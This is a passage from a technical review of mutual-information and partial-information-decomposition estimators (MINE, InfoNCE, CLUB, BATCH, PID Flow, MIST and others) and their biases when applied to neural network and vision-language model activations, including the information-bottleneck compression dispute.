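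The resulting parts don't add up to the information in the whole activation. For questions that require looking at the image, redundancy is 0.22 times that total, the two unique parts are 1.34 and 0.90 times, and synergy is 3.56 times, so together they are about six times the total. This is possible because $I_2$ can rise when a projection removes a large common component, as in the example with the coordinate of 10. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, the average synergy is 0.30, while the information in the whole activation is only 0.048.

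When computing GeoPID's synergy, Kim and colleagues subtract the value they obtain with mismatched images, a check that the count table lacks. For one model on MMBench, information in the synergy region fell from 0.415 with the right image to 0.032 with another image from the same category. Sampling noise would have affected both values, so most of the 0.415 depends on the pairing.

The synergy score is better read as a measure of how much the answer information depends on having the right image, which need not be synergy in the PID sense. If every question is "Is it day or night?", for example, the answer comes from the image alone, so all the information is unique to vision. Swapping the images would still destroy that information, so any trace of the answer in the synergy region would count as synergy. Another of the paper's results fits this reading. Across 308 combinations of model and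 benchmark, the synergy score has a rank correlation of 0.73 with the accuracy lost when the image is removed, and the undivided $I_2$ has almost the same correlation, 0.70.

### The choices left in a "parameter-free" method

The cluster count is only one of the decisions that these methods leave to the user.

| Method | Main assumption | What the user sets |
|---|---|---|
| Count table with IPFP or CVX | Samples in one cluster are interchangeable | Number of clusters, distance, random start |
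| Nearest neighbours | Density is constant within a neighbourhood | Number of neighbours, distance |
| HSIC | The kernel reflects relevant similarity | Kernel, bandwidth |
| Matrix-based Rényi | Same-label samples point the same way | Kernel, scaling of the vectors |
| Gaussian PID | Covariances contain all the dependence | Compression to fewer dimensions |
| GeoPID | Shared content lies along shared directions | Numbers of directions, angle threshold |

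The choice of distance is the easiest of these choices to overlook. Multiplying one coordinate of an embedding by ten doesn't change the embedding's mutual information with the output, because the multiplication can be reversed. But k-means will then group the samples mostly by that coordinate, and nearest-neighbour and Gaussian-kernel methods will also depend mostly on it. Of the methods in the table, only the Gaussian PID gives the same answer after any invertible linear change of coordinates within a source, and it loses that property if the user first compresses the activations to their strongest directions.

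An image occupies hundreds of token positions in a vision-language model, but a count table needs one vector per sample, so the positions have to be pooled before clustering. Averaging over 500 positions shrinks a detail that appears at only one of them by a factor of 500, and the detail is then unlikely to affect the K-means clusters. Using the last token keeps whatever information the model has gathered there by that layer, which may be a mixture of image and text. Two researchers could run the same estimator on the same model and get different values for the image's contribution just because they pooled differently.

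Kim and colleagues tested how much one such setting can matter by varying the number of vision-unique directions from 16 to 512 on six models and three benchmarks. The average vision-unique information more than tripled, from 0.015 to 0.048, but the ranking of the six models never changed. They kept the other direction counts fixed, so the test doesn't show whether the ranking would hold under a different split between shared and unique directions.

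## How trained estimators work and what they assume

A trained estimator leaves the choice of clusters, distances or kernels to a neural network. In the most common design, this network is a critic, which takes a sample of $X$ and a sample of $Y$ and scores how well they belong together. A fixed formula then converts the scores into an estimate in bits. The proof behind this formula assumes exact averages, but a real estimator can only approximate them. Even with exact averages, the estimate is exact only if the critic is perfect, which no real critic is.

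### The Donsker-Varadhan bound

Let $P$ be the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$, and $Q$ the distribution they would have if they were independent. The recorded pairs are samples from $P$, and shuffling the $Y$ values across pairs gives samples that behave like draws from $Q$. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the two, $D(P\,\|\,Q)$. For any critic $T(x,y)$ with finite averages, the Donsker-Varadhan (DV) bound is

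$$I(X;Y)\;\ge\;\mathbb E_P[T]-\log \mathbb E_Q[e^{T}]$$

where $\mathbb E_P$ and $\mathbb E_Q$ are averages over the two distributions. The proof takes only a few lines. Use the critic to reweight $Q$, which gives a new distribution $G = Q\,e^{T}/\,\mathbb E_Q[e^{T}]$. The log of $G/Q$ is then $T-\log\mathbb E_Q[e^{T}]$, so the right side of the bound is the average of $\log(G/Q)$ over $P$. Subtracting it from the mutual information leaves

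$$\mathbb E_P\!\left[\log\frac{P}{Q}\right]-\mathbb E_P\!\left[\log\frac{G}{Q}\right]=\mathbb E_P\!\left[\log\frac{P}{G}\right]=D(P\,\|\,G)\;\ge\;0$$

The shortfall is itself a KL divergence, and it disappears when $T$ equals $\log(P/Q)$ plus any constant.

*MINE* (2018) turned the bound into an estimator by making $T$ a neural network, estimating both averages from samples, and training the network to maximise the result. In one of its experiments, this network, called the critic, has two layers of 512 units. Noise is added to the input and to each layer, which makes it harder for the critic to memorise individual pairs.

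A critic that is too weak can't get close to $\log(P/Q)$, so the estimate is too low. *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) gives this as a formal property of MINE in the limit of large samples. Overfitting can make the estimate too high. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated continuous variables, so the true value is zero, and no recorded pair reappears among the shuffled ones. A flexible critic can learn to score every recorded pair $c$ and every shuffled pair 0. The first average is then $c$ and the second term is $\log 1 = 0$, so the estimate is $c$, which grows for as long as training continues.

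The network therefore has to be flexible enough to approximate the right critic but simple enough not to memorise the sample. *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences* (2021) gives bounds for MINE that include the errors from both the finite network and the finite sample. The original analysis of MINE's sample complexity left out the error from the finite network.

Scoring fresh pairs removes the reward for memorising, but the logarithm can still make the estimate far too large. Suppose $X$ takes 1,024 values with equal probability and $Y$ is a copy of it, so they share 10 bits. The best critic gives a high score to matching pairs and a hugely negative score to all others. Only one shuffled pair in 1,024 matches on average, so a set of 500 shuffled pairs contains no match 61% of the time. The average of $e^{T}$ is then almost zero, and its logarithm is hugely negative, which inflates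 the estimate.

*MIST* (Gritsai, Richards and colleagues, 2025) tested several estimators on synthetic data with 10 to 500 samples and true mutual information values up to 40. A plain DV estimator had a mean squared error in the millions even with 300 to 500 samples.

One remedy replaces the logarithm with a straight line that lies above it. Since $\log z \le z-1$, $\mathbb E_P[T]-\mathbb E_Q[e^{T}]+1$ is also a lower bound, known as NWJ after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan. Its sample average on fresh pairs has no bias from the logarithm, but the bound is never tighter than DV for the same critic. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) describes a continuous family of bounds between the two, with DV the tightest and NWJ the loosest.

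### InfoNCE and its ceiling

InfoNCE turns the problem into a quiz. The critic sees one $x$ and $K$ candidate values of $y$. The first candidate came with $x$ and the other $K-1$ come from other samples. With a positive score $f(x,y)$ for each candidate, the estimate is

$$\hat I = \log K + \left\langle \log\frac{f(x,y_1)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} f(x,y_j)}\right\rangle$$

The fraction is the probability that the critic assigns to the right candidate. A critic that can't distinguish the candidates assigns each of the $K$ candidates a probability of $1/K$, which makes the estimate 0. The fraction can't exceed 1, so the estimate can't exceed $\log K$. With 512 candidates, the estimate can't exceed 9 bits, even if the variables share more information than that.

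*On Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning for Visual Representations* (2020) explains the ceiling. Its derivation starts from an exact bound that contains a normalising constant, replaces the constant's logarithm with a straight line as NWJ does, and estimates the constant from the candidates. InfoNCE includes the true $y$ among these candidates, so the score of $y$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, which stops the estimate from exploding but also caps it.

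For the 10-bit copy above, the best possible critic with 512 candidates gives an estimate of about 8.5 bits. This is below even the ceiling, because in 39% of quizzes another candidate also has the right value by chance. *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021) shows that the best critic's estimate approaches the true value as $K$ grows.

The ceiling also limits the error from overfitting. If the critic has memorised its training pairs, the InfoNCE estimate for two unrelated variables can be as high as 9 bits, whereas the MINE estimate could be arbitrarily large. On fresh pairs, the InfoNCE estimate is on average a lower bound on the mutual information, for any critic and any $K$.

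*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) describes this as a tradeoff between bias and variance. NWJ has low bias but high variance, and InfoNCE has the reverse. The paper combines the two with a weight $\alpha$ that raises the ceiling to $\log(K/\alpha)$. With $K=512$ candidates and $\alpha=0.01$, the ceiling is 15.6 bits, but the estimates are noisier.

The ceiling hardly matters for a four-option multiple-choice answer, which has at most 2 bits to explain, but it does matter when the target is an embedding or another continuous quantity. An InfoNCE estimate would need more than four million candidates to reach the 22 bits that Wu and colleagues find in the last layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B.

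### CLUB, an upper bound with a condition

All the bounds so far lie below the truth. CLUB, the contrastive log-ratio upper bound that Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2020, is meant to lie above it. It trains a network $q(y\mid x)$ to predict $Y$ from $X$ and compares how well the network predicts the real partner and a random one:

$$\text{CLUB} = \mathbb E_P[\log q(y\mid x)] - \mathbb E_Q[\log q(y\mid x)]$$

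If $q$ is the true conditional distribution, the result is never below the mutual information. With a learned $q$, some algebra gives the exact gap. Write $\bar q(x,y)=p(x)\,q(y\mid x)$ for the joint distribution that the network implies. Then

$$\text{CLUB} - I(X;Y) = D(Q\,\|\,\bar q)-D(P\,\|\,\bar q)$$

CLUB is an upper bound only while the network describes the real pairs better than it describes the shuffled ones.

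The feature from the first section that agrees with a yes/no answer nine times in ten carries 0.53 bits of information about that answer. If the network has learned the correct probability of 90%, CLUB gives 1.27 bits, which is more than the answer's entropy of 1 bit. If the network underfits and predicts 60%, CLUB gives 0.23 bits, which is below the true value, so it is no longer an upper bound. If the network is overconfident and predicts 99%, CLUB gives 2.65 bits, even on fresh data.

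| Estimator | Critic too weak | Overfitted, scored on its training pairs | Overfitted, scored on fresh pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINE (Donsker-Varadhan) | Too low | Too high, without limit | Usually too low, but unstable |
| InfoNCE | Too low | Too high, up to $\log K$ | Too low on average |
| CLUB | Can fall below the truth, even to 0 | Too high, without limit | Too high if overconfident |

The direction of the error is harder to predict for attribution, which takes differences of these estimates. For example, the information the image adds to the question is $I(X_1,X_2;Y)-I(X_2;Y)$. If a critic underestimates the first quantity by 0.3 bits and the second by 0.5 bits, both estimates are valid lower bounds, but their difference is 0.2 bits too high.

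### A critic that erases the synergy

In some cases the critic's architecture determines the result before training starts. In the earlier XOR example, coding each input as $+1$ or $-1$ makes the output the product $y=x_1x_2$. The two inputs together carry 1 bit about $y$, and all of that information is synergy.

Suppose first that the critic is linear in the inputs, with weights that may depend on $y$:

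$$T = a_y x_1 + b_y x_2 + c_y$$

Each input alone is independent of $y$, so this critic has the same average over real triples as over shuffled ones. The logarithm of the average of $e^{T}$ is at least the average of $T$, so the DV estimate can't exceed 0 with any weights or any amount of data.

Now give the critic a single extra feature, the product of all three variables, and set $T = w\,y\,x_1x_2$. In the real data this product is always 1, so the first average is $w$. After shuffling it is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, so the average of $e^{T}$ is $\cosh w$, and the estimate is

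$$w-\ln\cosh w$$

This is 0.82 bits (0.57 nats) at $w=1$ and 0.97 bits at $w=2$, and it approaches 1 bit ($\ln 2$ nats) as $w$ grows. A researcher who used the linear critic would conclude that the inputs don't interact, but adding the product to the critic would show that the inputs act only through their interaction.

Making the network larger doesn't necessarily help. The argument against the linear critic applies whenever $T$ is the sum of a function of $x_1$ and $y$ and a function of $x_2$ and $y$. Even if each function is a network with a billion parameters, the estimate for XOR is at most 0. The same holds for InfoNCE if $\log f$ has this form. A critic can represent the synergy only if it processes both sources together before producing its score.

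A critic that does so can find the full bit, even when the studied model stores the two inputs separately and never multiplies them.

### BATCH, step by step

MINE, InfoNCE and CLUB estimate one mutual information at a time, while BATCH, from Liang and colleagues, estimates all four parts of a decomposition. Like the count-table methods, BATCH estimates the minimum information $I^*$ over all distributions in $\Delta_p$, but its sources can be long continuous vectors. The target must still take a finite set of values.

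1. Train one classifier to predict $y$ from $x_1$, another to predict it from $x_2$, and a third to predict it from both. Freeze all three.
2. Draw a batch of $m$ samples. Two encoders, each a three-layer network with 32 hidden units, turn every $x_1$ and every $x_2$ in the batch into one vector per possible label.
3. For each label $y$, stack these vectors into matrices $H_1$ and $H_2$ and compute $A_y=\exp(H_1H_2^{\mathsf T})$. This is a table with a row for each $x_1$ and a column for each $x_2$, and its entries are unnormalised probabilities that the two occur together with label $y$.
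4. Rescale the tables with Sinkhorn's algorithm, so that each row has the label probabilities $\hat p(y\mid x_1)$ and each column has $\hat p(y\mid x_2)$. The result is a candidate distribution $\tilde q$.
5. Compute the information that $\tilde q$ gives the two sources about $y$, and adjust the encoders to make it smaller. Then return to step 2 with a new batch.

After training, the information under $\tilde q$ serves as $I^*$, the classifiers supply the other mutual informations, and subtraction gives the four parts. (The appendix prints redundancy as $I^*$ itself, but with that formula the parts don't add up to the total.)

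The most consequential assumption is that each classifier in step 1 extracts all the information its input contains about the label. Consider a target made of two independent bits, one per source, so each source has 1 bit of unique information. Suppose the second classifier fails to learn its bit and always predicts the base rate, while the third classifier, which takes both sources as input, learns both bits. BATCH then treats the second source as uninformative by itself. $I^*$ is 1 bit and the total is 2 bits, so the second source's unique bit appears as synergy. If the target is instead a single bit that both sources copy, the same failure makes 1 bit of redundancy appear unique to the first source.

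Liang and colleagues discuss the opposite failure, a joint classifier that is too weak. It lowers the estimated synergy and leaves the other parts unchanged, so they recommend trying more complex joint models until the estimate stops rising. Their advice works only if the researcher scores the classifiers on fresh data, because an overfitted joint classifier would also raise the estimate. The single-source classifiers must improve too, or their weaknesses will count as synergy.

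In a study of a model's own predictions, the label probabilities usually come from running the model with one input disabled. To see what video alone contributes, Fang and colleagues replace the audio embeddings with random noise that has the same mean and variance in each dimension. They assume that a model fed noise behaves like a model without audio. The less probability the model puts on the valid answer options, the more they blend its prediction with a uniform one. Xiu and colleagues instead replace the prediction with a uniform one when that probability falls below a threshold. Both rules remove information from the predictions they change, and if they remove more from the single-input runs than from the full run, the difference counts as synergy.

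The encoders and the product in steps 2 and 3 limit which distributions BATCH can represent. The optimal $q$ often gives some input pairs zero probability. For AND, it makes the two inputs always equal, and in an experiment with Gaussian clusters, Liang and colleagues found that the best distribution put all its probability on points where the two coordinates are equal. BATCH can only approximate such a solution, because an exponential of finite numbers is never exactly zero. Liang and colleagues list the limited expressivity of the network and the similarity matrix among the method's caveats, but they also found that the values were not sensitive to the settings as long as training converged.

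If the search stops above the true minimum, $I^*$ is too high, which makes synergy and redundancy too low and both unique parts too high, all by the same amount. The estimates from an incomplete search therefore resemble those from a model that keeps its modalities separate.

Step 4 assumes that the two single-source classifiers give the same overall frequency for each label. Suppose that in a batch of 256, the image classifier's probabilities for "yes" add up to 140 and the text classifier's add up to 120. No table can have rows that total 140 and columns that total 120. Sinkhorn's algorithm then alternates between matching the row totals and matching the column totals without ever satisfying both, and the result depends on which it matched last. In that case, $\tilde q$ is outside $\Delta_p$.

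In step 5, each update treats the batch as the full dataset, so an $x_1$ can pair only with the $x_2$ values in the same batch. Liang and colleagues use batches of 256 samples, which allow 65,536 pairings per label, while a dataset of 50,000 samples allows 2.5 billion. The best partner for a given $x_1$ will usually be missing from the batch, which again tends to leave $I^*$ too high. Liang and colleagues acknowledge the restriction and use large batches to reduce it. Fang and colleagues average their per-sample values over 50 random batches, which reduces the random variation from the choice of batch but doesn't add possible partners within a batch.

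The encoders keep what they learn from one batch to the next, so the same network handles all samples instead of each sample being solved separately. This amortisation makes BATCH practical on large datasets, but an unusual sample gets whatever pairing suits most of the data.

Liang and colleagues write that BATCH generally finds more synergy than CVX, because clustering loses information. Their VQA 2.0 results show the opposite, with 0.16 bits of synergy from BATCH and 4.92 from CVX. They describe keeping only the questions with yes/no answers, and such an answer holds at most 1 bit. The CVX parts add up to 6.58, so they can't be information about that answer in bits. The BATCH parts add up to 0.49, which is within the limit.

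### PID Flow

Wu and colleagues measure LLaVA layer by layer with PID Flow, a pipeline that they published in February 2026. It trains a network to reshape the activations so that the Gaussian formulas apply to them. At each layer it goes through four stages:

1. Average the activations over all image positions to get one vector, and over all question positions to get another.
2. Compress each vector with principal component analysis (PCA), keeping the directions that account for 95% of the variance.
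3. Train a normalizing flow, a network made only of invertible steps, to transform the compressed data into a Gaussian.
4. Compute the mutual informations from correlations, and take the smaller of the two single-source values as the redundancy.

The first two stages discard information in ways the previous section described for clustering. The lamp's state could easily lie in the 5% of variance that PCA removes. Wu and colleagues varied the number of retained dimensions from 16 to 64 and tried other ways of pooling, and the qualitative pattern across layers stayed the same. This is good evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on those settings, but it doesn't rule out an error common to all of them, such as one from the Gaussian step.

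A more basic issue is that the paper describes the flow in stage 3 in two ways. In the main text, the flow transforms the image and question vectors but not the target. The paper's invariance theorem covers this case, so the flow loses no information about $Y$.

The closed formula in stage 4, however, misses the synergy in XOR, as the Gaussian PID in the previous section does, even when each source is Gaussian. For example, let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent Gaussian numbers, and let the answer be "yes" when they have the same sign. The sources are already Gaussian, so the flow doesn't need to change them, yet the formula returns 0 bits of synergy when the correct value is 1 bit. Low synergy from this version of the pipeline is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't combine its inputs.

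A discrete answer also can't be jointly Gaussian with any other variable. If the answer is the sign of one Gaussian number, the two share 1 bit of information, but their correlation is 0.80, so the Gaussian formula gives only 0.73 bits.

The result can depend on which flow the training finds. For example, if a source has two Gaussian coordinates, a flow can rotate each point around the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. The rotation is invertible and the distribution stays Gaussian, so this flow solves the training problem as well as one that leaves the points unchanged. But the rotation can destroy a linear relation between the source and the answer, and with it most of the information that the formula can detect.

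The appendix describes a different procedure, in which one flow transforms the question vector and the target together, and a second flow transforms the image vector and the target together. The invariance theorem doesn't cover this case, because an invertible map of a pair can move information from one member to the other. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are Gaussian with correlation 0.9, so they share 1.2 bits. Replacing $Y$ with $(Y-0.9X)/\sqrt{0.19}$ is invertible, because $Y$ can be recovered from the new variable and $X$, but the new pair is independent and so shares 0 bits.

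The training aim stated in the appendix makes this worse. Training is meant to make each transformed pair approximately standard Gaussian, but the parts of a standard Gaussian are uncorrelated. If that aim is taken literally, a perfectly trained flow would always give 0 bits, and any positive score would measure how far the training fell short. The two flows also produce different versions of the target, but the formula for joint information requires a single version.

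Two maps can make $X$ and $Y$ jointly Gaussian without this loss if one acts only on $X$, the other acts only on $Y$, and the target Gaussian can have correlations. Gritsai and colleagues mention an earlier estimator, MIENF, which uses two flows that preserve the mutual information.

The paper also defines the target in two ways. The main text calls it discrete and identifies it with the task label, while the appendix defines it as the model's logit (its raw score) for the correct answer. A continuous logit would avoid the entropy limit that makes 22 bits impossible for an ordinary answer. However, if the target is a single number, the Gaussian formula gives 22 bits only when the sources explain all but about one part in 18 trillion of its variance.

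Overfitting is another possible source of error. Each flow trains for 10,000 steps with 128 samples per step, and each task has at least 900 samples. With 900, training would use each sample more than 1,400 times. According to the appendix, training and evaluation use separate samples, so memorisation wouldn't directly inflate the score, but an overfitted flow may not make new samples Gaussian.

The checks that Wu and colleagues report do not settle these issues. One check is that the four parts add up to the total within 1%, but the formulas define synergy as what is left after subtracting the other parts, so the parts would add up even if every mutual information estimate were wrong. The minimum rule should make one of the two unique parts exactly zero, yet for the category-selection task the paper reports 15.40 bits unique to language and 5.31 unique to vision. The printed formulas can't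 have produced both values from one set of estimates. Wu and colleagues advise caution about absolute bit values and put more weight on the trends across layers.

### Estimators trained in advance

A third option, between the trained and training-free methods, is to train a network once on synthetic data and then run it on the activations under study without further training. Because the user never fits the network to those activations, it can't memorise them.

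*InfoNet* (2024) describes an attention-based network of this kind. Training maximises a dual form of mutual information (the DV bound is one such form) over a large set of simulated distributions. Once trained, the network takes a dataset and returns an estimate directly. The paper reports that the network balances speed and accuracy well and that its estimates keep the order of the true values. The correct order may be enough for a researcher who only wants to know which of two layers carries more information.

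Gritsai and colleagues treat estimating mutual information as supervised learning. They generated 625,000 synthetic datasets with known mutual information from 16 families of distributions, each dataset with 10 to 500 samples and 2 to 32 dimensions. They started from simple distributions and applied invertible transformations to each variable, which made the data more complicated without changing the mutual information. Their network, MIST, takes a whole dataset as input, regardless of the order of its samples, and is trained to predict the true mutual information by minimizing squared error.

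The table compares MIST's mean squared error on test data with that of the nearest-neighbour estimator of Kraskov and colleagues (KSG) and two trained critics. "Seen" families are those that appeared in MIST's training data.

| Estimator | Seen, 10–100 samples | Seen, 300–500 samples | Unseen, 10–100 samples | Unseen, 300–500 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIST | 3.1 | 0.28 | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| KSG | 30 | 27 | 37 | 43 |
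| InfoNCE | 140 | 32 | 320 | 50 |
| MINE | 6,300 | 120,000 | 7,100 | 33,000 |

MIST is clearly the most accurate of these, including on unseen families, but the range of true values in the test favors it. With 500 samples, neither KSG nor InfoNCE can return estimates much above 6 nats, so both must greatly underestimate the largest values, which reach 40 nats. An answer with four options holds at most 1.4 nats, and the table's averages are a poor measure of accuracy at that scale because they mix large and small values.

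In the MIST columns, the error on seen families falls by a factor of eleven between fewer than 100 samples and more than 300, but the error on unseen families doesn't fall at all. The spread across test cases is wide, but this pattern is what one would expect if the remaining error comes from the estimator's training rather than from a lack of data. Gritsai and colleagues state that MIST is not guaranteed to reach the true value as the sample grows.

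Under squared error, the best prediction is the average true value among the training distributions that could have produced the observed dataset, so it depends on the mix of distributions in the training set. Suppose a small dataset is equally likely under two kinds of training distribution, one with 0 bits and one with 2. If the training set contains equal numbers of each, the estimator should output 1 bit. If nine in ten are of the first kind, it should output 0.2 bits for the same dataset. This estimator's inductive bias comes from its list of synthetic distributions, whereas BATCH's comes from its classifiers and PID Flow's from its Gaussian formula.

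Before measuring a vision-language model this way, a researcher has to ask whether its activations resemble the families on that list. The activations have thousands of dimensions, so the researcher must first compress them to 32 or fewer. In one experiment, Gritsai and colleagues trained only on datasets with fewer than 16 dimensions and 300 samples. The network worked on seen families at larger dimensions and on unseen families at familiar dimensions, but it performed poorly on unseen families at larger dimensions.

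Decomposition also requires the estimates to be consistent with one another. Adding a second source should never lower the information about the answer. If the estimate for image and question together falls below the estimate for the question alone, subtracting the second from the first gives negative information. Independent pieces of information should also add up. MIST roughly passed a test of independence but failed the data-processing and additivity tests.

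MIST can't supply $I^*$ either, for the same reason as the nearest-neighbour methods. A user could run it three times, once on each source and once on the pair, and use PID Flow's minimum rule for the redundancy instead.

These estimators are fast once trained. MIST took 3 hours and 45 minutes to train on one graphics processor, and each estimate then needs only one pass through the network, which makes it 4 to 80 times faster than KSG. A researcher could repeat a measurement on hundreds of shuffled or resampled datasets, which would be slow with an estimator that retrains each time. Researchers can also inspect and change the training set. Gritsai and colleagues suggest using normalizing flows to make synthetic data that resemble a particular kind of real data and have known mutual information, but they leave this for future work.

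## What theory proves about measuring information in networks

Better training and more data reduce some of the errors described so far, but a few limits hold for every estimator.

### A ceiling on guaranteed information

Many trained estimators aim for a lower bound, which would let a researcher claim that two variables share at least a certain amount of information. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that no such guarantee can be large unless it assumes something about the data. Their theorem covers any procedure that turns $N$ samples into a number and, whatever the distribution, stays below the true mutual information at least 99% of the time. With 50 or more samples from any distribution, the number is at most

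$$2\ln N + 5\ \text{nats}$$

at least 96% of the time. For 10,000 samples the ceiling is 23.4 nats. A guarantee of 100 bits (69 nats) would take about 90 trillion samples.

A companion theorem gives a lower ceiling of $\ln N$, or 9.2 nats for 10,000 samples, for lower bounds on the KL divergence $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ that use samples from $Q$. It holds even if $P$ is known exactly. The proof builds a second distribution, $Q'$, by replacing on average one draw in 10,000 from $Q$ with a draw from $P$. The divergence $D(P\,\|\,Q')$ is at most $\ln 10{,}000$, however large $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ is. But 37% of the time, a set of 10,000 draws from $Q'$ contains no replacements and is indistinguishable from a set drawn from $Q$. A procedure that rarely overestimates the divergence for $Q'$ must therefore return at most 9.2 nats for nearly all samples from $Q$ too.

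The lower ceiling applies to mutual information guarantees that treat the real pairs and the independent ones as two arbitrary distributions, as the Donsker-Varadhan bound does. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) concludes that the sample size must grow exponentially with the mutual information. The general theorem needs a separate proof, because $Q'$ is usually not a distribution of independent variables. InfoNCE stays within the limit because its estimate cannot exceed $\log K$. MINE can return larger values, but without a guarantee. The original MINE paper claimed that a polynomial number of samples was enough, but McAllester and Stratos traced the claim to a misapplied inequality.

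The theorem limits what a researcher can guarantee, so an estimator can avoid the limit by offering no guarantee or by making assumptions about the data.

| Method | How it avoids the limit | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of entropies | Returns an estimate, not a bound | Errors in either direction |
| KSG, MIST | Return estimates, not bounds | Errors in either direction |
| Gaussian formulas | Assume a family of distributions | Dependence outside the covariances goes missing |
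| Small count tables | Assume fewer possible values than samples | The information can't exceed the log of the number of values |

McAllester and Stratos propose estimating mutual information as a difference of entropies instead. One model predicts $X$ by itself, another predicts $X$ from $Y$, and the estimate is the drop in average log loss from the first to the second. On two 128-dimensional Gaussian vectors that shared 106.3 nats, this method returned 104.2, compared with 62.0 for a plain DV estimator, 34.6 for MINE and 4.85 for InfoNCE. These are best-case results, because McAllester and Stratos tuned each estimator's settings to bring it as close as possible to the known answer. On English-German sentence pairs the method gave 55 bits. On shuffled pairs it gave −2.6 bits, although mutual information cannot be negative.

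As with InfoNCE's ceiling, the limit matters for targets such as embeddings, images or the network's own input, but not for multiple-choice answers.

### Information in a deterministic network

A deterministic network always maps the same input $X$ to the same activations $T$. If both are continuous, $I(X;T)$ is generally infinite, because a real number has unlimited digits and can record the input to any precision. If $X$ takes a finite number of values and the activation function is strictly increasing, almost any choice of weights gives every input its own activations. $I(X;T)$ is then equal to $H(X)$ at every layer and throughout training. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, conclude that any rise or fall that researchers have measured in such networks must come from the estimate. (ReLU, which sets negative values to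 zero, is not strictly increasing and can merge inputs.)

To get a finite or changing value, a researcher has to divide the activations into bins or add noise to them. With bins, the result simplifies to

$$I(X;\mathrm{Bin}(T)) = H(\mathrm{Bin}(T))$$

because the input determines the bin. The score therefore measures how widely the activations spread over the bins. Suppose $X$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and the bins are 0.1 wide. A neuron that outputs $X$ fills ten bins and scores 3.3 bits, one that outputs $100X$ scores 10 bits, and one that outputs $0.001X$ scores 0. All three neurons record $X$ perfectly.

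Attribution has the same difficulty. Suppose we treat the recorded samples as the whole distribution, and no two of them share an image vector or a question vector. Such uniqueness is likely in later layers, where the question positions have already attended to the image. Either vector alone then identifies the sample and therefore its answer, so the exact decomposition assigns all $H(Y)$ bits to redundancy, whatever the model does. An estimator can return a different result only by treating nearby vectors as alike, and clusters, kernels and smooth critics each define "nearby" differently.

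### The dispute over the compression phase

One dispute shows how much this choice can matter. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained small networks to label patterns of 12 binary inputs yes or no. There are 4,096 such patterns, so $H(X)$ is 12 bits. The neurons used tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens at −1 and 1, and the researchers divided this range into 30 equal bins to measure information.

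The layers gained information about the label in a short first phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer second phase. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this loss compression. They attributed it to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from small random batches of data, and believed it was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning. They also recognised that mutual information is uninformative for deterministic functions unless some noise is present.

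In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment, then changed one part of it at a time. Goldfeld and colleagues instead added noise to every hidden neuron during both training and use, so that the information was finite without any bins.

| Network and measurement | Does information about the input fall? | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
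| tanh, 30 equal bins | Yes | Both original and replication |
| ReLU, 100 equal bins | No, in the ReLU layers | Saxe and colleagues |
| tanh, trained on all data at once, without random batches | Yes | Saxe and colleagues |
| tanh, trained on 30% of the data | Yes, although the network overfits | Saxe and colleagues |
| tanh, bins evenly spaced before the tanh | No, in most layers | Saxe and colleagues |
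| tanh, built-in noise | Yes | Goldfeld and colleagues |
| tanh, built-in noise, weights kept nearly orthonormal | No, apart from small early changes | Goldfeld and colleagues |
| ReLU, built-in noise | Hardly at all | Goldfeld and colleagues |
| Linear, built-in noise | Yes | Goldfeld and colleagues |

Saxe and colleagues explain the fall in the score with a single tanh neuron. As its weight grows from a small value, its outputs first spread over more bins. Once the weight is large, nearly every output is close to −1 or 1 and lands in one of the two end bins, so the score drops to about 1 bit. A ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit, so its positive outputs keep spreading as the weight grows.

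The change of bins is the strongest evidence in the table because it did not alter the network or its training. The new bins were narrow near −1 and 1, where the tanh outputs cluster, and most of the compression disappeared. At full machine precision, the information in most layers stayed at 12 bits.

Compression appeared even in the experiment without random batches, which counts against randomness in the updates as its cause. The link between compression and generalisation is also weak. The tanh network with built-in noise reached 97% accuracy with compression, and the version with nearly orthonormal weights reached 98% without it. Saxe and colleagues also found networks that generalised without compressing and networks that compressed while overfitting.

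However, Goldfeld and colleagues also found compression in a linear network and in a tiny network with leaky ReLU, a ReLU variant that never flattens out, so the activation function is not the whole explanation. In both networks, the information fell when the activations of inputs from the same class moved so close together that the noise blurred them. They showed that binned entropy also tracks this clustering. The 2017 curves therefore reflected a real change in the geometry of the layers, but not a loss of mutual information.

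Even with built-in noise, measuring information takes many samples. The error bound that Goldfeld and colleagues proved for their estimator would have required 4 billion samples for an error of about 0.8 nats. They used 4 million, after checking that more samples did not change the result. The noise level also matters, because strong noise makes inputs of the same class hard to tell apart from the start, so little information is lost when they cluster.

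Later results are mixed. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports compression in networks without saturating activation functions, using bins and noise that adapt to the activations. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a dissertation by Schwartz-Ziv, lists other studies that found compression in ReLU networks. One of them, on handwritten digits, found it only with weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

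*Information Bottleneck* (2021), by Lorenzen and colleagues, uses quantized networks, whose activations take a limited set of values, so the information can be calculated exactly instead of estimated. According to *The learning phases in NN* (2022), they observed compression consistently only in the output layer, and a 2021 review by Geiger considered the absence of compression more likely. These findings do not support compression as a general phase of learning.

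### What should stay the same when the coordinates change

When information is measured by adding noise to activations or binning them, the scale of the activations affects the result. Saxe and colleagues give a minimal example, a linear network that multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$. Dividing $w_1$ by 10 and multiplying $w_2$ by 10 leaves the output unchanged. But if $w_1$ starts at 1 and the input and measurement noise both have variance 1, this change reduces the hidden layer's measured information about the input from 0.5 bits to 0.007 bits.

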